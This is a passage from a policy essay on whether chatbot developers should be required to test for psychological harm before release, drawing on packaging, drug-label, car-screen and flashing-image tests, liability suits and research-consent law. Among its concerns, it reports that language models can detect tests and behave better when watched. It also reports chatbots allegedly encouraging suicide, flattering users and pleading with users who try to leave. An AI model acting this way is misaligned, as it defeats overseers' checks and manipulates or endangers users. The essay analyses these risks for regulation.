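In 1984 the economist W. Kip Viscusi reported no clear effect of the caps on aspirin poisonings, and argued that parents who trusted the caps had become less careful with medicines in general. Some parents probably did become less careful, but the later fall in deaths makes it unlikely that this cancelled out the whole benefit.

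Children still get hold of pills, often without having to get past a child-resistant cap. In one set of cases described by CDC, the US public health agency, someone had failed to close the cap properly in 18% of incidents and had moved the medicine to another container in 25%. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, reports a 2017 study of 4,496 calls to poison centres about young children who had got hold of pills while unsupervised. In 72% of the calls, the child was two or younger and so should find the caps harder to open than the children on the test panel do. Similarly, a teenager using a parent's chatbot account would get no protection from a children's version, however carefully it had been tested.

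The caps can also fail to keep children out. Pharmacy Times (2007) describes a news investigation in which children aged three to eight easily opened local pharmacy containers that appeared to meet the federal standard. Some of those children were older than the standard covers, and a few children in any group will be able to open a package that one in five four-year-olds can open.

### Labels and the Opill studies

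When people buy a medicine without a prescription, no doctor checks that it suits them. The FDA therefore asks makers to test whether customers can use the drug safely with only the label to guide them. Opill, a daily contraceptive pill, went on sale without a prescription after the agency approved the change in July 2023. Its maker had run the three usual kinds of study. FDA (2023), a briefing by the agency's reviewers for its outside advisers, describes them.

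In a label-comprehension study, people read the label and answer questions about imaginary customers, with the label still in front of them. Opill's maker tested 477 women and girls on 14 essential messages. For each message, the researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share who understood it, and the lower end had to reach 90%. This is stricter than the packaging rule, because a good score from a small or lucky sample is not enough. Seven of the 14 messages missed the threshold. While 99% of participants understood that they should take one tablet a day, only 84% understood that people who have had breast cancer should not take the pill.

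A self-selection study asks people whether the pill is right for them personally. In one, 195 of 206 women who had had breast cancer correctly ruled themselves out, which was enough to pass. But only 5% of the women had limited literacy, and the FDA usually asks for about a third, to match the population. A larger study asked 1,772 people the same question. Reviewers judged that 92 of them should have ruled themselves out or asked a doctor first, and that only 25 did. The company counted 66 out of 78, and its 66 included people who said the pill was suitable for them but then declined to buy it.

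People were also worse at applying a warning than at understanding it. In the comprehension study, 86% understood that a woman with unexplained bleeding between periods should see a doctor before taking the pill. In the larger self-selection study, 17 of the 25 people who had such bleeding and had not discussed it with a doctor failed to rule themselves out. The labels in the two studies differed slightly and 25 is a small number, but the gap is wide. A notice that people with a history of psychosis should not use a companion chatbot might fail in the same way, particularly with those who do not believe they were ever ill.

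In the actual-use study, 883 people took the pill at home for up to 24 weeks and kept an electronic diary. According to their diaries, 261 of them (30%) took more tablets than they had received. NCHR, an American health research group, told the FDA's advisers that two-thirds of these people had reported taking over 20% more doses than they were given. Participants were paid for each diary day they completed, could fill in days up to ten days late, and were asked repeatedly whether they had taken another tablet. The FDA never established which of these features caused the over-reporting. Researchers running a chatbot trial could check people's reported use against the developer's logs, but they would have no such check on how people say they feel.

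The advisers nevertheless voted unanimously in favour, and the FDA approved the change. In *Decisional Memorandum* (2023), Murry, a deputy director at the agency, calls the unreliable diaries the most difficult part of the decision but judges that the likely benefit outweighed the doubts. Murry expected roughly 7 pregnancies a year for every 100 users, or somewhat more, compared with 14 to 28 with condoms or spermicides, and 35% of the people in the study had been using no contraception.

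The FDA describes its thresholds for these studies as targets, and an application that misses one is not automatically rejected. That flexibility probably led to a good decision on Opill, but it lets people disagree about what the results mean. *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill*, a published study of Opill's label, concluded that a diverse group of people had understood it well.

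### Screens in cars

In 2013 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published voluntary guidelines on how much a driver should have to look away from the road to use a car's built-in screen, for example to choose a song. The guidelines do not cover phones or voice controls.

The procedure in NHTSA (2013) uses 24 drivers who have never used the device, six in each of four age bands (18 to 24, 25 to 39, 40 to 54, and 55 or older), with equal numbers of men and women. After some practice, each driver follows another car at 50 miles an hour in a simulator while doing one task, such as entering an address. Cameras or an eye tracker record every glance away from the road.

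At least 21 of the 24 drivers must meet each of three limits. Their glances away from the road must average no more than 2 seconds, no more than 15% of those glances may last longer than 2 seconds, and they must total no more than 12 seconds. If the task fails, the guidelines recommend that the screen block it while the car is moving. Carmakers can instead use goggles that turn opaque every 1.5 seconds and measure how much viewing time people need to finish the task.

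A panel of 24 is enough because every driver produces a useful measurement. A task that 95% of drivers could do within a given limit would meet that limit in about 97% of tests, while a task that only 70% could do within the limit would meet it in about 4%. The test is much less reliable for borderline designs. If 85% of drivers could stay within the limit, the task would meet it in about half of tests, and a carmaker that failed could try again with 24 new drivers.

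NHTSA chose to measure glances because studies of real driving had linked time spent looking away from the road to crashes. It rejected other measures, such as how well people kept to their lane, because they had no established link to crash risk. It based the limits on the principle that no task should distract drivers more than tuning a radio by hand. The agency assessed its proposed limits in an experiment with 72 drivers, but some commenters on the draft objected that it had not shown tasks longer than 12 seconds to be less safe.

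NHTSA did not try to test video, because its procedure works only for tasks with a defined beginning and end, and someone can watch video indefinitely. Its guidelines instead recommend blocking video unrelated to driving, automatically scrolling text and social media posts for drivers. Infinite scroll and companion chatbots also lack a natural stopping point. If legislators cannot devise a test for such a feature, they could follow NHTSA's approach and restrict it in the riskiest setting, for example by turning off automatic play for children at night. Such a restriction is quick and cheap to impose, but it also stops harmless use.

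It is unclear whether the guidelines reduced crashes. In 2017, researchers working for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that many new cars still let people do very demanding tasks while driving, such as programming the navigation system. A voluntary test gives a carmaker little reason to remove a feature that customers like.

### Flashing images

In December 1997 an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* showed red and blue flashes alternating about 12 times a second. Nearly 700 Japanese viewers, most of them children, went to hospital. Many had suffered seizures, and most of the viewers who had seizures had no history of epilepsy, so a warning addressed to people with epilepsy would not have applied to them.

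British regulators had already limited flashing on television after an advertisement triggered seizures in 1993, and Japanese broadcasters adopted similar limits after the *Pokémon* episode. Ofcom's current guidance defines a flash as part of the picture brightening and then darkening, or the reverse, by at least 20 candelas per square metre, when the darker image is below 160. Broadcasters may not show more than three flashes within a second if they cover more than a quarter of the screen. Changes to or from a saturated red are potentially harmful at any brightness.

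Software can check a recording against these limits before anyone watches it. People judge flashing poorly by eye because video that breaks the limits does not always look flashy, according to the trade news site 4rfv. In Britain an advertisement must pass a flashing test before it can be cleared for television, according to Clearcast's *Flash Checklist (PSE)*. The test needs no viewers because researchers have already recorded the brain activity of photosensitive patients while showing them flashing lights.

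A panel of ordinary viewers would have been a poor alternative to the software. The Epilepsy Society estimates that 5% of people with epilepsy are photosensitive. Roughly 1 person in 100 has epilepsy, so about 1 in 2,000 people are at risk, and a panel of 100 would probably include none of them. The software protects this small group without anyone having to identify its members. A similar check for chatbots could be the best protection for people prone to psychosis, if researchers knew which features of a conversation were dangerous to them. Simulated users already make such checks easy to run, but the studies needed to justify a limit have not been done.

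Even a well-founded limit leaves some risk. ITU (2019), a recommendation from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, warns that guidelines cannot eliminate seizures and that nobody knows the cumulative risk of repeated flashing over a long period. Programmes can also break the rules. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Ofcom found that the talent show *The Voice* had exceeded the limits with more than five seconds of flashing lights. No broadcast since 1997 seems to have caused seizures on the scale seen that year. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the limits work, because such events were always rare.

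### Which chatbot harms could have a fixed test?

The packaging, driving and flashing tests each check for one narrow failure that appears within minutes, and regulators set a limit for each. These limits did not always come from precise science. The packaging test allows one child in five to open a pill bottle, but nobody calculated that this was the right number. The driving limit was based on tuning a radio, a distraction people already accepted.

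Several faults of chatbots and feeds are also narrow and quick to appear, as the table shows.

| Fault or harm | When it would show | Possible fixed test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide or self-harm | Within a conversation | Simulated users with graded replies | An agreed failure rate |
| Children cannot find crisis help or set a time limit | Within minutes | A panel of children, as for packaging | An agreed pass mark |
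| People stay longer than they meant to | Within an hour | Ask people to stop after ten minutes and count those who carry on | Evidence that this predicts compulsive use |
| Flattery makes people surer that they were right in a quarrel | Within an hour | A short experiment with a neutral comparison | An agreed limit on the effect |
| Dependence, loneliness or lost friendships | After weeks or years | None yet | An early sign that reliably predicts them |
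| Psychosis or mania | Unknown | None yet | Knowledge of what triggers them, and in whom |

The test of whether people can easily stop using a product deserves more attention than it has had. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, whose study of Replika appears earlier, also found that some companion apps plead with users or make them feel guilty when they try to say goodbye. A panel could measure the effect in an afternoon. Testers would randomly assign people to a version with pleading messages or one with a plain goodbye, ask them to leave at a set time, and compare how many are still talking five minutes later. Volunteers who know they are being watched may leave more promptly than they would at home, so a small difference between the versions could indicate a larger one in ordinary use.

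Testing rules for chatbots should also copy the adult panel used in the packaging rules to check that older people can open child-resistant caps. A chatbot that ended the conversation whenever someone mentioned feeling sad would do very well on a test for dangerous replies, but it would be useless to a person who needed to talk, and that person might move to a less careful product. A second test could require that, say, 90% of people with ordinary worries get a reply they find helpful, so that developers have to make the product useful as well as safe.

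### Products designed to the test

Critics of fixed tests object that companies will design products to pass them and do no more. The old packaging rules had this weakness because the adult panel included no one over 45, so a maker could comply with a cap that many older people could not open.

For packaging, however, designing to the test mostly does what the public wants. A cap that keeps children out in a nursery school test will probably keep them out at home, because the test measures what the law tries to prevent, which is children opening the package. The link between test results and ordinary use is weaker for a chatbot. A developer could train a model to stop flattering people in the test's standard quarrels, but the model might still flatter them about their business plans.

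Software can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars had contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Something similar could happen with a chatbot even if its developer did not intend to cheat, because language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Secret test conversations would help with this too, especially if regulators varied them and tested the version that customers actually use. NHTSA takes a modest precaution of this kind. Its guidelines let carmakers test their own employees if they do not know the product, but the agency excludes them from its own checks.

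A regulator also has to be able to correct a bad test quickly. CPSC proposed changes to its packaging test in October 1990 and issued the final rule in July 1995. Bottle caps changed little in that time. If a chatbot test took as long to correct, and the chatbot changed as often as GPT-4o did, more than 20 new versions could go through the faulty test before it was corrected.

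## Duties that act after release: product safety, consumer protection and liability

Most household products go on sale without a regulator's approval or a fixed test like the one for pill bottles. A company can sell a treadmill and hear from the authorities only after somebody gets hurt. The threat of a recall, fine or lawsuit is meant to make companies test beforehand, but they are often unlikely to face any of these for psychological harm.

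### Products in the home

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can set binding standards, but many of the products it oversees have none. For these, the main duty is to report problems. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must tell the commission within 24 hours. The commission also treats a company as knowing what it would have known if it had taken due care. Companies agree to most recalls. If a company refuses, the commission has to bring a formal case, which can take years.

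Peloton reported a hazard in its Tread+ treadmill only after it had received more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under the machine, and after a child had died. In 2021 it resisted the Consumer Product Safety Commission's public warning for nearly three weeks before agreeing to a recall. In 2023 it paid a penalty of about $19 million, mostly for reporting late.

The United States requires tests before sale for many children's products. Under a 2008 law, a laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission must test any product that is designed mainly for children of 12 or younger and covered by a safety rule. The maker must have the product tested again after a "material change", meaning one that a careful maker knows or should know could affect whether the product complies. This is a better trigger than the one in California's SB 1119, because a developer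 can tell that retraining could change a chatbot's behaviour before knowing whether it did.

The laboratories that test toys look for hazards such as lead, small parts and strong magnets, and no rule covers what a talking toy says. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model, had told testers where to find knives and discussed sex in detail. The bear's maker stopped selling it and OpenAI cut off the maker's access to its models, but the bear was back on sale within weeks.

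American product-safety law clearly covers a teddy bear and the software inside it, but probably not a chatbot that people use through a browser. The statute defines a consumer product as an "article", and the commission does not appear to have regulated a chatbot by itself. The law therefore gives chatbot developers almost no reason to test for psychological harm.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires more before release. A maker may sell only safe products, and before selling one it must analyse the risks and document the results, which it must keep for ten years. A digital change can count as a substantial modification if it raises the risk in a way not foreseen in the original analysis, so a company that gives its talking bear a new language model may have to repeat the analysis. But nobody has to approve the analysis before the product goes on sale, and the maker can often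 complete it without testing the product. The regulation also excludes services, which leaves out many chatbots.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices that covers software as well as physical goods. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This test is hard to apply to psychological harm, because a 1980 FTC policy statement says that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A month of loneliness might not count as substantial injury, though a suicide attempt surely would.

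The FTC has at least once treated a failure to test as part of an unfair practice. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and of failing to check the system's accuracy before deploying it. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for security. No court ruled on this theory, but a future commission could apply it to a developer that released a companion chatbot without checking how it responds to a suicidal user.

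Deception law leads to more testing because it requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, a rule called substantiation. For health benefits, the FTC generally expects randomised trials on people. In 2016 the maker of the Lumosity brain-training games paid $2 million to settle charges that it had advertised benefits for memory and ageing without good enough evidence. A chatbot sold as a cure for loneliness would need the same kind of evidence, but one sold as "someone to talk to" would not. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to avoid health claims, much as medical-device law does.

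Companies also need evidence for their safety claims. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also accuse it of rushing from one model to the next with too little safety testing. A state that alleges deception can build its case on what the company told parents, which is easier to prove than what the chatbot did to each child. The drawback is that a developer can protect itself by promising less, without testing more.

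In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children, both before and after release. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used its power to study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. As of December 2026 it does not appear to have published any findings. A similar study of social media and video services began in December 2020 and took almost four years to produce a report. The answers could still be very useful, because outsiders know little about what most of these companies test.

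### Cars: certification first, recall later

An American carmaker can sell a new model without government safety approval. It certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars to check that they comply. If the maker decides that a car has a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the car free of charge. NHTSA can also order a recall for a defect that no standard covers. Under a law passed in 2000, large makers regularly send NHTSA figures on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, so the agency can notice a pattern before the maker reports one.

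*Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) cites the car and consumer-product laws as models. Nonnecke wants Congress to require chatbot developers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to children, and argues that a reasonableness standard would require less of a start-up than of a very large company. Nonnecke also credits NHTSA's five-star crash ratings with making carmakers compete on safety.

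Carmakers, however, certify against precise standards, while a duty of care would require a developer only to act reasonably. The developer might learn years later, from a judge, whether 200 simulated conversations had been enough. Self-certification would work better for narrow faults that could have a fixed test, such as encouraging self-harm. For harms that develop more slowly, a chatbot law could require developers to report figures regularly, as carmakers do to NHTSA. Developers already count conversations that show signs of crisis, and a regulator could compare the counts before and after each update.

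### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that the design of two platforms had harmed a user's mental health. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she became addicted to social media as a child and that the addiction worsened her mental health problems. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

Earlier in the Los Angeles cases, the court had ruled that social media platforms were not "products" under product liability law. That excluded strict liability, under which a maker pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. The court let claims of negligence, or failure to take reasonable care, go ahead. K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, partly because federal law shields platforms from responsibility for what other people post.

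After a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by both companies was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). In June, the judge refused to order a new trial. Both companies appealed in July, and an appeals court could still overturn the verdict.

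Six million dollars is a small sum for either company, but there are thousands of similar lawsuits. If 2,000 other plaintiffs each won as much, the total would be $12 billion. Meta settled a second test case during jury selection in October 2026. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap then settled with two plaintiffs, ending that trial before it began. The settlements suggest that the companies take the risk seriously, but do not establish how much testing a reasonable platform would have done.

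### The chatbot cases

In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with her case against Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. The ruling, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically viewed software as a service, so other judges may disagree with the ruling.

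The label can change who has to prove what. In a California case over a product's design, once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is close to the burden Russell wanted to place on developers, and a company with good results from pre-release trials would find it much easier to meet.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, as it did when users asked for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times.

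Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of users who had developed delusions and families of people who had died by suicide. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped the California cases, which numbered 12 according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have also sued.

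One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering (Tech Justice Law, 2026). His father told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*). These are one side's allegations, but if they are right, a test built around users who say they are in crisis could easily have missed the danger, because a conversation about Greek ethics looks harmless for most of its length.

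No jury appears to have decided a chatbot death case as of early December 2026.

### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

The EU's new liability directive imposes strict liability for products, including software, placed on the market after that date. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it fails to, they presume that the product was defective. They also presume a defect if the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. When a case is so complex that a defect or causal link would be excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

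A developer remains liable for defects introduced by updates under its control, and a substantial modification counts as a new product. The developer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may withdraw this defence. Because the defence depends on what science could have revealed, choosing not to look for a defect does not help a developer avoid liability.

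A legal duty to test would strengthen such claims, because a court could presume a product defective if its maker had skipped a required test. California's SB 1119, by contrast, does not let families sue over a missing risk assessment.

### Would liability be enough?

An economist might say that these lawsuits make a testing duty unnecessary. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will keep testing as long as another dollar of testing saves more than a dollar in damages. It knows its product better than a regulator does, and it can spend heavily on testing a risky companion app and very little on testing a spelling tool. Nobody has to define a pass mark, and harmless products reach the public without delay.

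The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that liability is a weak incentive to prevent harm when a company could not afford the damages or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. Suppose a trial costs $2 million and would reveal a fault that will otherwise seriously harm ten people, each of whom would be owed $5 million. A company that expected to pay them all would run the trial to avoid $50 million in damages. If it expected only one victim in 50 to win, its expected damages would be $1 million, and skipping the trial would be cheaper. A start-up with only $500,000 could lose no more than that, even if every victim won.

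Victims often lose because they cannot prove causation. In an earlier example, 10% of people using a chatbot became clearly more depressed, compared with 8% of those without one, so the chatbot caused about two of every ten cases among its users. A civil court generally asks whether the product more likely than not contributed to this person's illness. On the statistics alone, the chance is 20%, so all ten would lose, even if the chatbot had made two million of its 100 million users depressed. Conversely, if a product tripled the risk, every ill user might win, including the one-third who would have become ill anyway.

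Courts also hear evidence about the individual, which can help either side. Chat logs may show a chatbot encouraging a user's plan, while no comparable record exists of how a feed affected someone's mood. But defendants will look for other causes of the harm. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes. A randomised experiment would largely avoid this argument about other causes.

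Other harms are too small or too slow for anyone to sue over. If 50 million people each lose one friend because of a chatbot, none of them will hire a lawyer, and American courts seldom let people combine personal injury claims in a class action. K.G.M., who did sue, said her addiction began in childhood, and she was 20 when the verdict came.

### The incentive not to know

Liability can also discourage testing, because a company's own results can become evidence against it. In 2020 Meta ran a study called Project Mercury, in which some people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the work. The plaintiffs presented this as proof that the company had concealed unfavorable findings. Meta replied that the study's method was flawed.

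Meta may have been right about the method, but a lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to run such a study. A jury may punish a company that found a risk and released the product anyway. Punitive damages in California depend on showing something like conscious disregard for people's safety, and a company that never looked for the risk can at least say it didn't know about it.

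American law limits a manufacturer's ability to plead ignorance. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they must test their products. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI similarly argue that the lack of testing is itself a fault. Still, it is much harder to prove what a missing test would have found than to produce the results of one that was run. I think this difficulty is the best argument for compulsory testing. If every developer must run the same study, none can protect itself by staying ignorant, and running it no longer looks like an admission that something was wrong.

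Legislators could instead protect test results from use in court. A 2005 US law similarly lets hospitals share analyses of their mistakes with safety organisations without having to give them to plaintiffs, although patients' ordinary medical records remain available. A chatbot law could shield a developer's analysis but not the chat logs or the raw results. Full secrecy would go too far, because it would hide a known danger from the people it had injured. Strict liability also weakens the incentive to avoid testing, since a company pays for a defect whether or not it knew about the problem.

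### Lawsuits and people in crisis

More liability could make chatbots worse for some of the people it is meant to protect. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* discusses this argument by the law professor Jess Miers and a student, Ray Yeh. They argue that a company that may have to pay for any conversation later linked to a death cannot predict which conversations those will be, so it will give a crisis number at the first sign of sadness or end the chat. Someone who already knows about the crisis line may feel dismissed and go somewhere with less oversight. Miers and Yeh propose shielding providers that try to offer mental health support from some lawsuits.

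The benefits they have in mind are plausible, but the evidence is thin. In one survey they cite, 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those found it helpful, but people may also find flattery helpful. The argument about incentives is stronger. People whom a chatbot helps through a bad night do not appear in lawsuits, so courts see the failures and almost none of the successes.

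A broad liability shield would also protect a company whose chatbot encouraged a suicide because nobody had checked how it behaved over a long conversation. It would be better to offer limited protection to developers that had tested for both danger and helpfulness, since testers can count the people a chatbot helps and a court hearing a lawsuit cannot.

### Recalling software

Owners of a faulty treadmill have to hear about the recall and act on it, and many never do. A developer can replace a chatbot for everyone at once, as OpenAI did in about a day with GPT-4o. Carmakers already recall software this way, which makes recalls faster and easier, but the fix still has to be tested. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the warnings in its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and sent the fix over the internet. Four months later NHTSA opened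 an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

A chatbot regulator would first need the power to order a recall, which no US agency clearly has for stand-alone chatbots. Bernstein points out that most recalls are voluntary and that the power matters mainly because companies know it exists. Bernstein also argues that proposed bans on companion chatbots for children amount to recalls, because companies could return to the market once they had proved their products safe. This is true only if the law specifies what proof is enough.

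The order would identify the faulty version and require the developer to restore the last acceptable one, or to switch off a feature if no earlier version was safe. It would also have to cover other companies' products built on the same model, such as a talking bear. Developers would need to keep an old version ready to run and keep its security up to date.

Some users will want the recalled version back. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, people who had grown attached to the older model protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. A developer under a recall order could not restore the model.

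None of this works for a model that people have downloaded to their own computers. A regulator could tell websites to stop offering it, but existing copies would keep running, so testing before release matters much more for these models.

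## Consent: the test is itself an experiment on people

A duty to test products for psychological harm would require developers to expose people to possible harm. If a trial shows that a chatbot doubles the rate of psychosis, some participants will have become psychotic because they took part. Developers can screen out the worst versions with simulated users, but trials are needed only because simulations can't rule out all harm, so participants still face some risk. Medical researchers get informed consent by telling people the risks and letting them refuse. Online companies have usually not asked for consent, and the best-known dispute about this concerned an experiment much like those a testing duty might require.

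### Facebook's emotional-contagion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, which shows each user a selection of friends' posts (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). Kramer worked for Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University. They wanted to know whether emotions spread through text alone. Some researchers also suspected that reading about other people's happiness makes us feel worse, a possible psychological harm.

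Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the corresponding list. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from some users, and some of the negative ones from others. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden whenever the feed loaded, though it stayed visible on the friend's own page. For comparison groups, the software hid a similar share of posts at random.

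People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 in their own posts, and 0.4 more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words and 0.6 more positive ones. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, a fifth of the smallest shift in the earlier sample-size table. Seeing friends' positive posts therefore did not seem to depress people. But the researchers counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt, so they could not tell whether anyone had become seriously unhappy.

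The paper appeared in June 2014 and caused an outcry. It said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Forbes then reported that Facebook had added research to the policy's listed uses four months after the experiment. The only requirement for inclusion the paper mentions is viewing Facebook in English, so the sample may well have included teenagers and people with depression.

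The journal let the paper stand, but its editor-in-chief warned in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

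*Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* calls Facebook's study highly significant for policy makers, but holds that it manipulated and harmed its participants. Defenders reply that Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw, and that the company kept changing the rules for choosing them without asking anyone. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* treats the study as one of several attempts by businesses to understand their own products. The tiny average effects make serious, widespread harm unlikely, but Facebook could not have known that beforehand, and it could easily have told participants afterwards.

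### Why the research rules did not apply

The Common Rule is a set of US federal rules for research on people. According to HHS, the federal health department, it and 14 other departments and agencies adopted the rules in 1991. An institutional review board must approve a study before it begins, and participants must normally give informed consent. The board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the study poses minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. According to Health Information & the Law, minimal risk means that harm is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations.

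The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts or supports. Technology companies mostly pay for their own experiments, so the rule usually doesn't require them to get an ethics board's approval or participants' consent. The FDA has similar rules for trials of medicines and medical devices, whoever pays, but most companion chatbots are not devices. Working with a university can bring in an ethics board, as it did for OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab. Since 2002, Maryland has applied the federal rules to all research on people in the state. A law that required chatbot trials could apply those rules to the trials by adding one sentence.

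Researchers can ask for consent without spoiling a trial. People can agree to receive one of two versions without knowing which, and learn the details when the trial ends. However, those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

### The DETOUR Act

The US Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2019), known as the DETOUR Act, would have required the largest platforms to obtain consent. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced it and brought revised versions in 2021 and 2023. None became law. The 2021 version died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB3330* (2021), and AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023) lists the 2023 version as defunct.

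The first bill would have applied to online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in any 30-day period. It would have barred them from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each person's informed consent, and accepting the terms of service would not have counted as consent. Each company would have had to set up an independent review board with the power to veto experiments, and register it with the Federal Trade Commission. The 2021 version would also have required a company that had not obtained proper consent, and could not get it within two business days, to delete the data or stop the experiment.

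These rules would have prohibited the Facebook study as Facebook ran it. They would also complicate the A/B test with mood surveys described earlier, because a developer would have to get consent from everyone in both groups before assigning them to a version, not just from those it later invited to answer questions. Yet the developer could give the new version to all its users at once without asking for consent, because it would not be dividing them into groups. On its own, the DETOUR Act would therefore have made it easier to release a product than to find out what it does, but a testing duty would stop developers from releasing the product untested.

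The 2023 version covered only research with interventions "designed by the experimenter or researcher to alter or manipulate the emotions of users". A platform testing a feed meant to increase viewing could argue that the feed wasn't designed to alter emotions, even if it made people miserable. A safety study that compared warm and cold chatbots to see which left people lonelier would be more likely to need consent. Basing the consent requirement on the risk to participants would make more sense than basing it on the experimenter's purpose.

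The 2023 bill also did not recognise the consent of anyone under 17 and did not let parents consent for them, so a large developer could not have run a covered experiment on a 15-year-old even if the whole family agreed. If another law required that experiment before release, the developer could not lawfully offer the product to 15-year-olds. Some legislators might want that result, but they should vote for it openly. Otherwise, the two laws would need a common rule on parents' permission.

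### China's ethics reviews

China's research rules apply to companies. General rules from 2023 require an ethics review of research that tests, surveys or observes people, and companies are among the organisations responsible. In March 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued measures on the ethics review of AI research and development that may endanger, for example, human dignity or health.

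A company doing such work must set up an ethics committee that includes specialists in AI, ethics and law. The developer submits its testing methods, the intended users, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes. It must review approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them. This ongoing review is a useful addition to a pre-release duty, because a risk may become visible only after a trial has begun.

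Some projects also need a review by outside experts, with follow-up by the committee at least every six months. According to the ministry's explanation, these projects include "human-machine fusion systems" that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. The phrase fits a brain implant better than a chatbot. Even if a companion chatbot counted, its developer could skip the outside review if the product had already gone through a registration, filing or approval process that covered ethics. So the developer's own committee may be the only one that reviews it.

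The Chinese government is at least aware of the problem. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks that prompted a trial of the new ethics review system in selected regions.

### Is a controlled test the lesser wrong?

Defenders of compulsory trials argue that releasing an untested product is also an experiment, and a worse one. Suppose an update causes serious psychiatric symptoms in 0.1% of users, on top of a background rate of 0.07%. If the developer releases it to 100 million people at once, the update harms 100,000 of them. A trial that gave the update to 20,000 people and kept another 20,000 on the old version would harm about 20 and would probably detect the problem.

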